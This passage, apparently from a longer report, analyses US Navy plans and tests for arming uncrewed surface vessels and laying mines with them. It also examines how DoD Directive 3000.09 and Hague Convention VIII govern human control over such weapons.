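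Work next imagined a flotilla of fifty such ships under one commander. With four to six missiles each, they would carry 200 to 300 in total, as many as two or three destroyers could hold if the missiles were of similar size. Work did not specify the missiles' size, who would choose their targets or how an order to fire would reach the ships. Work, the Pentagon's second-highest official, seems to have been inviting naval officers to think of uses for the ship.

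In the interview before the ceremony, reported by Pellerin, Work was more cautious about the technology. He said the military was only at "the walking stage" with uncrewed surface vessels that operate out of sight of another ship. The heavier payload he mentioned was a sonar that an operator can lower to different depths. But he also saw a use for Sea Hunter in places that an enemy had made too dangerous for crewed ships, and hoped to see uncrewed flotillas in the western Pacific and the Persian Gulf within five years.

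The assurance about human control comes from Stewart, the Reuters reporter who had asked Littlefield about payloads. In *US Military Christens Self-piloting Ship* (MarineLink, 2016), Stewart wrote that Work had raised the possibility of someday arming Sea Hunter, but had stressed that humans would still make any decision to use "offensive lethal force". That phrase is from Stewart's paraphrase of Work. Neither Pellerin's report nor DARPA's published excerpts from the speeches include the assurance, and DARPA's excerpts also omit the missiles. Stewart quoted Work directly as saying, "There's no reason to be afraid of a ship like this."

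That reassurance was fair for the vessel at the pier, which was unarmed and about to start trials with an operator on board. It was less convincing for the armed flotillas Work had just described, because whether to fear them would depend on their weapons and the rules for using them, and neither existed in 2016. Work's promise described what American officials intended at the time, but nothing in the ship's design would have stopped a later administration from breaking it.

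### What "offensive" leaves open

The word comes from a paraphrase, so it would be wrong to treat it as a carefully drafted exception. Work may have used it loosely or not at all. The word still matters because the Navy already let some defensive weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, fire automatically. Under the assurance as Stewart reported it, an uncrewed ship could presumably do the same.

A promise to require a human decision only for offensive force would not cover defensive force that kills people. If a submarine fired a torpedo at an armed successor to Sea Hunter, the ship could automatically destroy the torpedo, which would kill nobody, or automatically fire back at the submarine, which might kill the whole crew. Both actions are defensive in the ordinary sense, and the Navy could call even the second one self-defense.

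The usual argument for automatic defense is also weaker on a ship without a crew. Phalanx may have to fire within seconds to save hundreds of sailors. On an uncrewed ship, an automatic weapon would protect only the ship, and Littlefield had said that the Navy could accept losing some. It is hard to see why a weapon should kill people without human approval to protect an expendable ship. The argument is stronger if the ship is guarding a crewed carrier nearby.

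Sparrow and Lucas consider a stricter version of the defensive rule, under which an autonomous vessel may attack only targets that are firing. They describe this as an obvious way to avoid hitting neutral warships, but expect it to make the vessels much less useful for strikes or for keeping an enemy out of an area. A vessel following the rule could still mistakenly attack a neutral ship that was firing in self-defense.

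Even for offensive force, Stewart's sentence is consistent with two very different arrangements. An officer might approve each missile, or might order a flotilla to sink every enemy warship in a certain area and leave it to find the targets.

### Reactions in 2016 and plans up to 2019

Some later accounts dropped the qualification "offensive". World Economic Forum's *Does this self-driving warship take us a step closer to robotic warfare?* (2016) reported that humans would retain the decision to use lethal force, a broader promise than in the Reuters story it drew on. It also noted that more than 1,000 robotics experts and AI researchers had signed a letter in 2015 calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons". The letter used the same adjective as Stewart, so, like Work's assurance, it did not address defensive uses.

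Raconteur quoted Work's assurance that there was no reason to be afraid, replied that "others may disagree", and noted that experts and policymakers met in Geneva a few days later to discuss limits on autonomous weapons. Peter Singer, an expert on robotic warfare at the think tank New America, was more concerned with the threat that had prompted the program. He told Stewart that the United States was working on submarine hunting because it was "deeply concerned" about Chinese and Russian advances. The two reactions are compatible, since the ship could counter a real threat and still lead toward weapons that need stricter rules.

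Within nine months, the Navy was talking about weapons more concretely than Work had. Rucker said in January 2017 that plans for Sea Hunter included replacing the turret on top, presumably the removable control station, with sensors, weapons and electronic warfare equipment. Rucker said the ship would "work with the surface force" but still needed an operator to supervise it. Defense One wrote that Pentagon doctrine required a human to decide on any use of lethal force. That claim, like the World Economic Forum's, was too broad, because Directive 3000.09 already allowed supervised automatic weapons to defend crewed ships against sudden attacks.

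Sea Hunter did not receive the weapons. Littlefield told Aitoro in April 2017 that DARPA was looking at many uses for the ship besides trailing submarines. But when DARPA handed over the ship in January 2018, the further tests it announced covered processing sensor data, teaching the ship new behaviors for particular missions and coordinating several vessels. In 2019, Seapower reported that the Navy had still not said whether it would test weapons on Sea Hunter.

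By then the Navy wanted to base other ships on Sea Hunter. Steven Walker, then DARPA's director, said the Navy was interested in how the ship could help with "distributed lethality", its plan to spread offensive weapons across many vessels so that an enemy could not disarm the fleet by sinking a few. According to Osborn, Captain Pete Small, who then ran the uncrewed maritime programs, told reporters that large and medium uncrewed ships would be a major part of the "future surface combatant force". The Navy proposed to buy ten of the large ships over five years and planned to put missiles on those.

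## Proposals and tests of missiles on uncrewed ships

The large uncrewed ships that the Navy proposed in 2019 were meant mainly as *adjunct magazines*, holding extra missiles for crewed warships. A destroyer captain who was low on missiles, or needed to save them, could have the uncrewed ship fire instead. The uncrewed ship would not have to find the target or decide whether to attack it.

### The argument for an adjunct magazine

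The argument for putting missiles on uncrewed ships begins with a shortage of launch cells on crewed ones. A destroyer has about 90 cells to hold both the missiles that defend it and nearby ships and the missiles it attacks with, and a long battle could empty them. The Navy was also retiring its cruisers, which have more cells. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2021) cites a June 2021 news report in which Vice Admiral James Kilby said the new uncrewed ships would replace the cells lost with the cruisers.

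Supporters argue that the Navy can put launch cells on cheaper hulls. An uncrewed ship needs no bunks, kitchen or drinking water, so it can cost less than a crewed ship carrying the same load. Navy and Pentagon leaders said that a fleet with many uncrewed ships would cost no more than the existing one for the same capability. That depends on the price of each ship and the number of missiles it carries, both of which the Navy has changed several times.

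Spreading the missiles across more ships should also make them harder for an enemy to destroy. Sinking a destroyer that carries 96 missiles removes all of them, but if six ships carry 16 each, sinking one removes only 16, and the enemy still has to detect, identify and track the other five. This matters most against China, whose long-range anti-ship missiles and targeting sensors are the main reason the Navy wants to spread out its fleet.

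But an enemy might not have to attack six uncrewed ships separately. All six depend on orders from elsewhere, so jamming their communications or sinking the ship that directs them could put several out of action at once. In their April 2026 testimony, Gassler and Trinque said that crewed ships would "assure command and control" of uncrewed ones in the hardest combat conditions. If that means a crewed ship has to stay fairly close, the Navy cannot scatter its missiles as widely as the argument implies.

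The last part of the argument is that, in a war, commanders could send uncrewed ships to places that would be useful for an attack but too dangerous for a crew. Gassler and Trinque similarly distinguished the new medium vessels from the FF(X), a planned frigate that will also carry weapons and equipment in containers. The frigate would take the missions that require people, and the uncrewed vessels would take greater risks. However, the people on the ship directing an uncrewed vessel are still in danger, as are any sailors who have to refuel or repair it at sea.

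The Navy could get the extra missiles, cheaper hulls and scattered ships it wants while a person on a destroyer approves every launch, so this argument does not require uncrewed ships to choose their own targets. The need to react faster, or to keep fighting after communications fail, might be a reason to let them choose, but that would have to be argued separately.

### The Large Unmanned Surface Vessel

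The Navy's first design for an uncrewed missile ship, the Large Unmanned Surface Vehicle (LUSV), was to be 200 to 300 feet long and displace 1,000 to 2,000 tons at full load, roughly seven to fourteen times as much as Sea Hunter. Navy briefings illustrated it with pictures of offshore oil and gas supply ships. The LUSV would mainly carry missiles for attacking ships and land targets, fired from launchers the Navy already used.

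In June 2021 the Navy told Congress that each ship would have 64 launch cells. It later said the correct number was 16 to 32, according to the Congressional Research Service. Matching a 96-cell destroyer would take three ships with 32 cells each, or six with 16.

The LUSV and the medium class, which the Navy called an "unmanned sensor-ship", would have divided work that a destroyer does alone. The medium ships would have helped to find targets, and the large ships would have carried missiles. People on crewed ships would have been in charge of the weapons.

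The Navy wanted the LUSV to be able to operate with people in the loop, with people on the loop, or fully autonomously. In a 2019 email to the Congressional Research Service, it defined "in the loop" as an operator watching or controlling the vessel continuously or nearly so. This definition describes how closely someone supervises the whole ship and does not necessarily require the ship to wait for approval before firing.

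The Navy testified in June 2021 that the LUSV would "initially" work alongside crewed warships and that a "man-in-the-loop" would have positive control over the use of its weapons. "Initially" clearly applies to working alongside crewed warships, but a reader could take it to cover human control of the weapons as well, which leaves some doubt about how long that control would last. The testimony also does not specify whether a person would approve each missile or a whole attack.

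A December 2020 plan called for 119 to 166 large and medium uncrewed vessels. Six months later, under a new administration, the range was 59 to 89. By 2023 the Navy intended to order nine LUSVs over four years, beginning with one for $315 million in fiscal year 2025. The nine would have cost about $2.3 billion, an average of $255 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In written answers to senators before his 2025 confirmation as Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle called the LUSV an "exquisite single-mission vessel" whose capabilities made it "mission-restricted and unaffordable", The Cipher Brief reported. "Exquisite" is Pentagon slang for highly specialized and expensive equipment. Caudle still wanted uncrewed ships in the fleet. The Navy gave up the separate large class that summer.

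### Missiles in shipping containers

The replacement program, MASC, treated the ship and its weapons as separate. In a July 2025 document sent to companies and reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, the Navy described the vessels' purpose as providing "the autonomous carrying capacity" for loads in containers. According to the Navy's budget papers, other programs might develop those loads. TWZ's *Navy Unmasks Its Vision For Fleet Of Uncrewed Modular Surface Attack Craft* explained that a vessel could carry equipment to watch an opponent, to keep the opponent from watching American forces, or to strike at long range.

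The Navy kept this approach when it replaced MASC with a marketplace for medium vessels in 2026. Gassler and Trinque listed sensors, communication relays, supplies and weapons as possible loads, and said containers would let the Navy add capabilities to the fleet quickly without building new ships.

An uncrewed ship could carry missiles in the Mk 70, a four-cell launcher housed in a forty-foot container. Workers in port load the missiles, lift the container onto the deck with a crane and connect it to the ship's power and communications. The cells lie flat during the voyage, and machinery raises them upright before firing. Each missile then leaves its cell much as it would on a destroyer.

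Most of the work that leads to a launch can happen off the uncrewed ship. Another ship, an aircraft or a satellite finds the target. People and computers on a crewed ship or on shore identify it, track it and choose a missile. Someone with the authority then orders the launch. The uncrewed ship receives the order and the target's position, and its launcher passes the position to the missile and fires it. If the target is moving, another ship or aircraft may have to send corrections to the missile during its flight.

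A launcher on its own therefore cannot search for targets. But the Navy could put more of the process on board, and it has already installed a version of the Aegis combat system on Mariner, one of the Overlord ships. How much an armed uncrewed ship could do without people would depend on the equipment and software connected to its launcher. An observer could not tell this by looking at the container.

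Containers also make it harder to classify a ship as armed or unarmed. The same vessel could carry radios on one voyage and Tomahawks on the next, without any change to its hull, so a statement about its weapons may be out of date after its next visit to port. This uncertainty may help the Navy, because an enemy who cannot see inside the containers has to treat every such ship as a possible missile carrier.

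### How many missiles for the money?

The new vessels are much cheaper than the LUSV, but each would carry far fewer missiles. The table compares how many of each type of ship would be needed to carry 96 launch cells, about as many as one destroyer has. It uses the Navy's 2023 budget plan for the LUSV and the average price in the September 2026 order for the medium vessels, without adjusting for inflation. It assumes that each medium vessel carries one Mk 70.

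| Ship | Cells per ship | Price per ship | Ships for 96 cells | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUSV with the larger launcher | 32 | $255 million | 3 | about $770 million |
| LUSV with the smaller launcher | 16 | $255 million | 6 | about $1.5 billion |
| Medium vessel with one Mk 70 | 4 | $40 million | 24 | about $960 million |

The price of the medium vessels presumably does not include the launchers, and none of the totals includes missiles. On these figures, the small ships are not clearly a cheaper way to carry missiles. An enemy would have to find twenty-four ships instead of three or six, and the Navy could also use them for other work, but people would have to supervise, refuel and maintain all twenty-four.

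According to *All About the Navy's MUSV* (Collins, 2026), the Navy planned to acquire 36 medium vessels in fiscal year 2026 and more in each of the next five years. It ordered 30. If each of those 30 carried a Mk 70, they would add 120 missiles to the fleet, about as many as one and a quarter destroyers carry.

The Navy may not want to use uncrewed vessels as missile stores, which was the original idea. Gassler and Trinque compared them to the Scouting Force, a group of cruisers and destroyers that the Navy created about a century ago to search for the enemy ahead of its main fleet. They expected uncrewed vessels to scout, screen other ships, harass the enemy and wear down its forces, while the crewed "Main Battle Force" provided "the mass to finish the job". A scout might still carry a few missiles, but its main contribution would be information, as Sea Hunter's was supposed to be.

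### The launch from Ranger

The Strategic Capabilities Office and the Navy fired an SM-6 missile from Ranger, one of the Overlord ships, while the LUSV was still a design study. The Pentagon made the launch public on 3 September 2021 with a short video.

The message accompanying the video named the ship and the missile and mentioned a "modular launcher". It did not identify a target or report a hit. It also did not say who ordered the launch, where that person was, or whether anyone was on board. The Overlord ships usually sailed with a few people aboard, so the video could show either a launch started by a technician on the ship or one ordered by satellite from a distant command center, which would be a much more demanding test.

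The test showed that a ship of this kind can carry and fire one of the Navy's larger missiles. The ship remained in service, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy Cancels and Reboots its $2.1 Billion Drone Boat Rapid Procurement Program* includes a Navy photograph of Ranger crossing the Pacific for an exercise in 2022. The SM-6 and its launch cells were already in use on destroyers, so firing the missile was probably not the hardest part of the adjunct magazine idea. It is harder to get a valid order and an accurate target position to a ship with nobody aboard while an enemy is trying to prevent it, and the Pentagon did not say that it had tested this.

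### Smaller boats and smaller missiles

Other launches used boats much smaller than Ranger. *Navy surface drone fires its first missile during Middle East exercise* (Ziezulewicz, 2023) reported that a T38 Devil Ray, a fast boat made by MARTAC, had fired a miniature missile. The headline's "first" needs qualifying, because Ranger had launched its SM-6 two years earlier and Spartan Scout, another small Navy boat, had fired missiles in 2012. None of these vessels came from DARPA's program. The launches are precedents for arming uncrewed vessels in general, but they provide little evidence about whether a ship like Sea Hunter could fire large missiles far from shore.

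The most informative of these tests took place off Hawaii in the summer of 2026, during Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a large multinational exercise led by the US Navy. The vessel was a Surveyor, a 65-foot uncrewed craft with a tall rigid sail, made by the company Saildrone. It fired two Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles (JAGMs). The military designed the JAGM for aircraft, and it is small enough for a helicopter to carry several. The SM-6 is many times heavier and flies much farther.

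Saildrone's account of the test, in Seapower Magazine's *Saildrone and Lockheed Martin Demonstrate Missile Launch from Saildrone USV* (2026), gives more detail about weapons control than the Pentagon gave for Ranger. The Surveyor worked with the strike group of the carrier Theodore Roosevelt and used the Navy's Adjunct Remote Engagement System (ARES), which Saildrone describes as "a remotely operated combat system". The target data were for a "surrogate high-speed surface craft", a stand-in for an enemy fast boat. *Sail-powered drone fires guided missiles in US Navy live-fire test* (Szondy, 2026) adds that the data came from the strike group's sensors.

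This is close to the arrangement the adjunct magazine requires. Sensors elsewhere supplied the target, a remote system handled the engagement, and the uncrewed craft carried and fired the missiles. Saildrone called the event an advance in "autonomous naval warfare", but "autonomous" describes the vessel's sailing better than its firing, because a remotely operated combat system implies a human operator.

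Saildrone did not say who that person was, whether they were on a ship or on shore, or whether they approved the two missiles separately. It also did not report that either missile hit anything. A surrogate could have been a boat that the missiles were meant to strike, or one that supplied realistic data while they flew elsewhere. The company had an obvious reason to report a hit, although the Navy may have restricted what it could say.

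During the test, the Surveyor also carried a sensor that listens for radar signals without transmitting. Together with an MH-60 helicopter, it detected and identified a radar standing in for an enemy's, a step that could come before an attack. A vessel that can do this helps find targets as well as carrying weapons, so the division between sensor ships and missile ships in the Navy's earlier plans may not last. Saildrone did not say that the radar detection helped direct the missiles.

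Saildrone and the missile's maker, Lockheed Martin, prepared the demonstration in six months. They described it as the first in a series leading up to the Spectre, a 170-foot vessel that they want to equip with the Mk 70. Richard Jenkins, Saildrone's founder, said the JAGM test reduced the risk of fitting the larger launcher. It probably did so for remote control and communications, but it would have revealed less about how a light vessel withstands the weight and blast of a much bigger missile.

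### Missile plans for Sea Hunter, Seahawk and Defiant

Official statements about missiles on the ships that DARPA began have been vague. Robert Work and Captain Jon Rucker mentioned weapons only as a possibility for Sea Hunter. Seahawk had no weapons when Leidos delivered it in 2021 and was meant mainly to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026).

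The Navy's budget papers for fiscal year 2026, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describe Sea Hunter and Seahawk as "experimentation vessels" and say Defiant would be used to test equipment and tactics. The passage assigns no weapon to any of the three. However, the Navy expected what it learned from the prototypes to shape the requirements for MASC, and it had told companies that MASC vessels would attack ships and targets on land.

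By mid-2021, Sea Hunter and the Overlord ships had operated autonomously for a combined total of more than 3,100 hours. Those hours tested navigation and reliability, which a missile ship would also need, but they provide almost no evidence about the control of weapons.

### With the Theodore Roosevelt

On 14 October 2026, Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao told an Army conference in Washington that the Theodore Roosevelt's strike group had deployed with an uncrewed ship. It was the first carrier group to deploy with one too large for another ship to carry. Cao called it "a force multiplier" and added, "Imagine having more guns out there." Vincent (2026) reported in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* that the group was heading for the Middle East.

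Cao did not name the vessel, and called it "medium-sized" in one sentence and "large-size" in the next. Several Navy spokespersons declined to clarify when Vincent asked, and the Pentagon referred questions back to the Navy. A source at Leidos also referred questions to the Navy, because it now owns Sea Hunter and Seahawk.

The vessel is very probably Seahawk. Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) reported that Leidos confirmed on 8 September that Seahawk was operating with the strike group. Breaking Defense had reported a plan to send it, and in September the Navy released pictures of Seahawk practicing refueling with the destroyer Chafee. The dates do not quite match. Cao said the group deployed on 8 October, but Naval Today reported that it left San Diego in late September. Leidos made its statement before either date, so it may have been referring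 to training before the voyage.

Naval Today also reported that, according to Leidos, Seahawk can switch to another communications link if its main one fails. It has also followed a series of waypoints without GPS and stayed on course when the signal returned. It can automatically steer around areas that its supervisors have marked as off limits. These abilities would help a ship keep up with a carrier while its signals are being jammed. They concern where the ship goes, and Leidos did not connect them with weapons.

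The Navy has not said what Seahawk is carrying, and The Maritime Executive noted that details of its configuration for the deployment were not public. Cao's remark is weak evidence that the ship has weapons, because "guns" may have loosely meant military strength and "imagine" could just as easily refer to later ships. Seahawk was unarmed in 2021, but it may not be now, because the Navy has had five years to add equipment.

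The Navy has not said that it installed ARES or a launcher on Seahawk, and Saildrone does not mention the ship in its account. In the RIMPAC test, the Roosevelt's strike group worked with an uncrewed craft that fired missiles. A few months later the group deployed with Seahawk, a larger uncrewed ship, so at least some people in the group had recent experience with ARES.

Seahawk could be a force multiplier without any weapons. If it carries the surveillance equipment and sonar it was designed for, it could search an area that the carrier group would otherwise need a destroyer to cover. The destroyer could then stay near the carrier with its missiles, and could fire them at targets Seahawk found.

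## Mines laid by uncrewed ships

A naval mine is an explosive left in the water to damage ships or submarines that come near it. To lay mines, an uncrewed ship would only have to sail to the right place and drop them. It would not need a missile launcher or a target's position. Human control becomes a problem once the mines are laid, because a mine can sink a ship weeks after the vessel that laid it has left.

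At Sea Hunter's christening in 2016, Robert Work imagined flotillas for mine warfare, a term navies use for both laying and clearing mines. He did not specify which the flotillas would do. Prabhakar, DARPA's director, spoke only of clearing mines.

The Navy already clears mines with uncrewed boats. NAVSEA describes one that tows a noise generator and a magnetic cable to set off mines that react to ships. The same boat can instead tow a sonar to find mines. In July 2022, the Navy declared the sweeping equipment ready for initial use. Sea Hunter's 2017 tests with mine countermeasures gear also concerned clearing mines. None of this is evidence that an uncrewed ship can lay a minefield, or that the Navy wants one to. Errors in laying mines would also create a new danger, rather than leave in place one that somebody else created.

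### Why send a ship without a crew?

The most detailed published argument for uncrewed minelayers predates Sea Hunter. In 2013 RAND, a research organization working for the Navy, published *U.S. Navy Employment Options for Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, which assessed 62 possible jobs for USVs. The study rated 27 jobs, including minelaying, "highly suitable". It rated openly following a submarine, the job DARPA was designing Sea Hunter to do, "less suitable", partly because this might provoke the other side. Littlefield, Sea Hunter's program manager, was one of the study's reviewers.

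In RAND's concept, the vessel would leave a pier or a larger ship, follow a programmed track and release mines at set positions, preferably from under the hull so that observers could not see the release. It would have to avoid other traffic. If an enemy came close, it might have to maneuver away or sink itself to avoid capture.

Minelaying is dangerous because the most useful minefields are often just outside an enemy's ports, and slow because each mine has to go in a planned position. The principal American mine, the Quickstrike, is based on a 500- or 1,000-pound bomb, according to Seapower. The Navy's new medium vessels must carry at least 25 metric tons, the weight of about 55 of the larger mines. If, for illustration, a vessel dropped them a quarter of a nautical mile apart at 10 knots, it would spend about 80 minutes on a predictable course near a hostile coast. Few commanders would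 want to send a crew to do this.

In 2013 the United States laid mines only from aircraft, so the main benefit of using an uncrewed ship would have been keeping aircrews out of danger. RAND also expected a large uncrewed ship to carry more mines than a combat aircraft, cost less, and free the aircraft for other work. Mines dropped from the air make a splash that can help an enemy find them. An underwater vehicle would be better hidden than a ship, but one of similar size would carry less and not travel as far. RAND suggested that the ship tow an underwater vehicle on a tether several miles long, and that the underwater vehicle release the mines.

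Mines can trap an enemy's ships in port or keep them out. They can also pressure a government, as when American aircraft mined Haiphong Harbor during negotiations with North Vietnam. Cancian (2022), in *An Offensive Minelaying Campaign Against China*, proposed mining the Taiwan Strait in a crisis to delay a Chinese move against Taiwan, and considered this more forceful than diplomacy but less risky than combat. Cancian thought existing equipment was enough. If so, uncrewed ships might make such a campaign safer or cheaper but would not be necessary.

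### Proposals, but no minelaying ship

RAND found that nobody was developing a USV to lay mines, and put the technology in its least mature category. It added that the Navy could in principle modify the hull DARPA was developing, which became Sea Hunter.

Six years later, the US Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) listed "Mine Warfare (i.e., mining)" among the projected missions of its planned medium and large uncrewed ships, separately from mine countermeasures. It listed Sea Hunter as one of the projects those ships would build on. But mining was only a possible later mission, after the scouting and missile roles planned for the first ships. A NAVSEA chart of the Navy's long-term plans for USVs also included "Mining".

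Other officials treated offensive mining and uncrewed systems as separate subjects. Fabey (2019) reported that Major General David Coffman, the Navy's director of expeditionary warfare, wanted more offensive mining capability and faster development of uncrewed systems for mine countermeasures.

Minelaying then seems to have dropped out of the Navy's public plans for these ships. Naval Today's *US naval tech firm rolls out new MASC USVs* (2025) lists mine countermeasures, but not minelaying, among the missions in the Navy's July 2025 request for MASC designs. In 2026, Gassler and Trinque listed "weapon systems" among the container loads, a term broad enough to cover mines, but did not mention mines.

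The Navy has not announced any funding or tests for laying mines from an uncrewed surface ship. It may have funded or tested this in secret, since the missions of the new medium vessels are classified.

The Navy has paid for an uncrewed underwater minelayer. Naval Today's *US Navy testing expendable underwater mining drone* (2026) describes MEDUSA, an expendable vehicle that a submarine releases. General Dynamics has been developing it since September 2024 with the Unmanned Maritime Systems Program Office, which also ran Sea Hunter and Seahawk, though MEDUSA is not descended from either ship. MEDUSA shows that the Navy preferred a vehicle that is hard to see for its first uncrewed minelaying program.

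The lack of a surface program may have as much to do with the Navy's organization as with technology. Seapower reported that Winnefeld, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Navy had no community of officers who specialized in laying mines and no admiral who championed minelaying. He called laying and countering mines "dramatically different", so expertise in clearing mines does not substitute for expertise in laying them.

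### Nobody chooses the victim

Before a minefield is laid, people decide where it will go, when the mines will become active and, for the more complicated types, what kind of ship should set them off. After that, a mine's trigger or sensor determines which ship it attacks, without a further human decision, possibly when the nearest American is hundreds of miles away.

For a USV that destroys enemy mines, RAND assumed that a person would have to look at each suspected mine over a reliable link and approve the charge used against it. For a USV that lays mines, RAND listed navigation and the ability to release them at specified locations, but no requirement that a person approve a mine's detonation against a ship.

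Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". A mine that recognizes a ship by its sound fits this definition quite well, so the directive might seem to cover it.

But the directive has always excluded mines. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), "does not apply" to "mines; or unexploded explosive ordnance", among other things. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists "Mines" as a separate exclusion. Neither version gives a reason, and the 2023 glossary does not define a mine.

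### Three mines and one exclusion

A *contact mine* explodes when a hull strikes it. The directive's exclusion of mines makes little difference for this type, because the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and a contact mine identifies nothing. It is also an unguided munition, which the directive excludes separately. The directive regulates weapons in which software takes over part of a human judgment, but a contact mine can be very dangerous without software. It is the least discriminating naval mine, since a ferry can set it off as easily as a warship.

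The Department of Defense's 2023 text excludes mines, but this is much harder to justify for a mine that releases a homing torpedo, such as the CAPTOR. The mine has to distinguish a submarine from other sources of noise before it fires, and the torpedo then steers itself to the target. The text expressly covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", but it does not settle whether the torpedo is just part of the mine or becomes a guided munition once it leaves the casing.

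The directive applies when an uncrewed ship detects a submarine and fires a torpedo at it without human approval. The ship could instead lower the same torpedo to the seabed in a canister that has its own sensor and fires the torpedo at the same submarine a day later. If the canister counts as a mine, the directive does not apply, even though no person chooses the submarine in either case. The main differences are that the canister stays in one place and that the ship has left.

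Some mines can move, so staying in place is not a reliable test of whether a weapon is a mine. RAND noted that the Navy had recently retired a mine that could travel some distance under its own power after launch, and suggested that mobile mines would help hide where a USV had laid them. USNI Blog's *The Moor-pedo* argues that a new kind of uncrewed underwater weapon could change antisubmarine and surface warfare as well as mining. As such weapons become more capable, it matters more whether the Navy calls them mines.

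A mine that people can switch on and off remotely allows more control than either of these, but how much more depends on what the switch does. If an operator watches a channel and detonates the mine under a chosen ship, a human is in the loop. If the operator only arms the field on Monday and disarms it on Friday, the mines select their own targets for four days. The operator then controls when the field is dangerous, but has only indirect control over which ships it endangers.

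The switch also has to work through seawater, which blocks most radio signals. Designers must decide what a mine will do if it loses contact with its operator. If it turns itself off, passing ships are safer, but an enemy could clear the field by jamming the signal. If it stays armed, it is more useful in a war but may be impossible to turn off. The 2023 directive requires the weapons it covers to have clear procedures for turning functions on and off and to report their status to operators. A remotely switched mine could probably meet those requirements better than any other mine, but the directive's exclusion of mines applies to it too.

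### The law of 1907

Mines outside the directive are still subject to international law. Hague Convention VIII covers "automatic contact mines". Governments agreed to it in 1907, after drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War had killed civilian sailors.

The convention bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after "the person who laid them" loses control of them. An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. Countries at war must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. When the war ends, they must do their utmost to remove their mines and must tell the former enemy where they laid anchored mines off its coast.

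Most of these duties fall on governments, so they still apply when a ship has no crew. In early 1984, people working for an American agency mined Nicaraguan ports without public warning. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the United States was responsible, and that mining without warning breached the humanitarian principles behind the convention. By the same reasoning, a state is presumably responsible for mines laid by its software.

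A government can announce a danger zone accurately only if it knows where the mines are, which would be harder without a crew. On a crewed minelayer, an officer can record each position and notice if a mine fails to release. An uncrewed ship would have to keep that record itself and send it home, but a radio message might reveal the ship's position, so its supervisors might have to wait for the record. If the enemy jammed the ship's satellite navigation, the record could be wrong. If the enemy sank the ship after it had laid 30 of its 55 mines, there might be no record of where the 30 were or whether the other 25 had gone down with the ship. Announcing a larger zone would allow for this uncertainty but close more sea to civilian traffic.

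Devices inside the mine make it safe when it drifts or breaks loose, so no sailor needs to be present. A crew could inspect those devices on the day of laying, but on an uncrewed ship the last inspection might be in port, weeks earlier. The phrase "the person who laid them" is also hard to apply when nobody is aboard. The sensible reading is that the hour begins when the ship releases a drifting mine, unless somebody can still control it, and that the commander who ordered the laying is responsible for the result.

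A larger weakness of the convention is that its detailed rules cover contact mines, while many modern mines react to a ship's sound, magnetism or pressure. The court's reasoning in the Nicaragua case supports applying at least the duty to warn more widely. The convention also binds its parties only if every country in the war has joined it, although some of its principles apply as custom. It does not require anyone to test whether a mine's software can distinguish a warship from a tanker.

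### Should the directive cover mines?

A defender of the exclusion can say that mines have been in use for well over a century and have their own law. A commander decides where to put them, and most cannot move to seek targets elsewhere. Ships can avoid a danger zone if the government announces it, but a warning about a missile already in flight would be of no use to a neutral ship. Pentagon rules outside the directive still require lawyers to review new weapons. Much of the directive, including its AI principles and its requirements for testing software against adaptive enemies, would make little sense for a mine with a simple contact trigger.

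These arguments work well for simple mines in announced fields but less well for covert mining, in which the enemy, and possibly everyone else, is not supposed to know that the field exists. Maritime Magazines lists USVs among the vessels that could lay mines covertly, alongside fishing boats and cargo ships. Neutral ships cannot know to avoid a secret field until the government decides that military needs permit a warning.

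Critics can also point out that the directive treats weapons differently because of what they are called. It requires covered weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area their commanders intended, and otherwise to stop or get further instructions. Those limits would be valuable for a mine that waits unattended for weeks. The omission of mines matters more with uncrewed ships. Commanders have had to risk aircraft, submarines or crews to mine an enemy's coast, and may do it more readily when they are risking only a $40 million ship with no one aboard.

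The critics have the better argument about torpedo-releasing mines and any other mine whose software classifies targets, but the defenders have the better one about contact mines. The Pentagon could address both arguments by limiting the exclusion to mines that do not identify what sets them off. The 2023 directive also set up a working group that advises the services, when they ask, on whether a weapon needs senior approval. Even if the exclusion stays as it is, the Navy could consult this group before putting a torpedo mine on an uncrewed ship, but it could also decide that the exclusion makes this unnecessary.

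## How Directive 3000.09 classifies an armed uncrewed ship

Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, but it covers missiles, guns and explosive boats. It classifies these weapons mainly by whether a person selects the target. A ship that crosses the Pacific with nobody steering it can still count as a semi-autonomous weapon system, as long as a person chose what it fires at.

The version of Directive 3000.09 in force dates from January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the deadline as 90 days. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December.

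### Three definitions

The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

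None of these definitions mentions navigation. An uncrewed ship that sails 5,000 miles by itself and then fires at a frigate an officer picked out is semi-autonomous. If a sailor steers a patrol boat while its gun finds and shoots at targets unaided, the gun is an autonomous weapon system.

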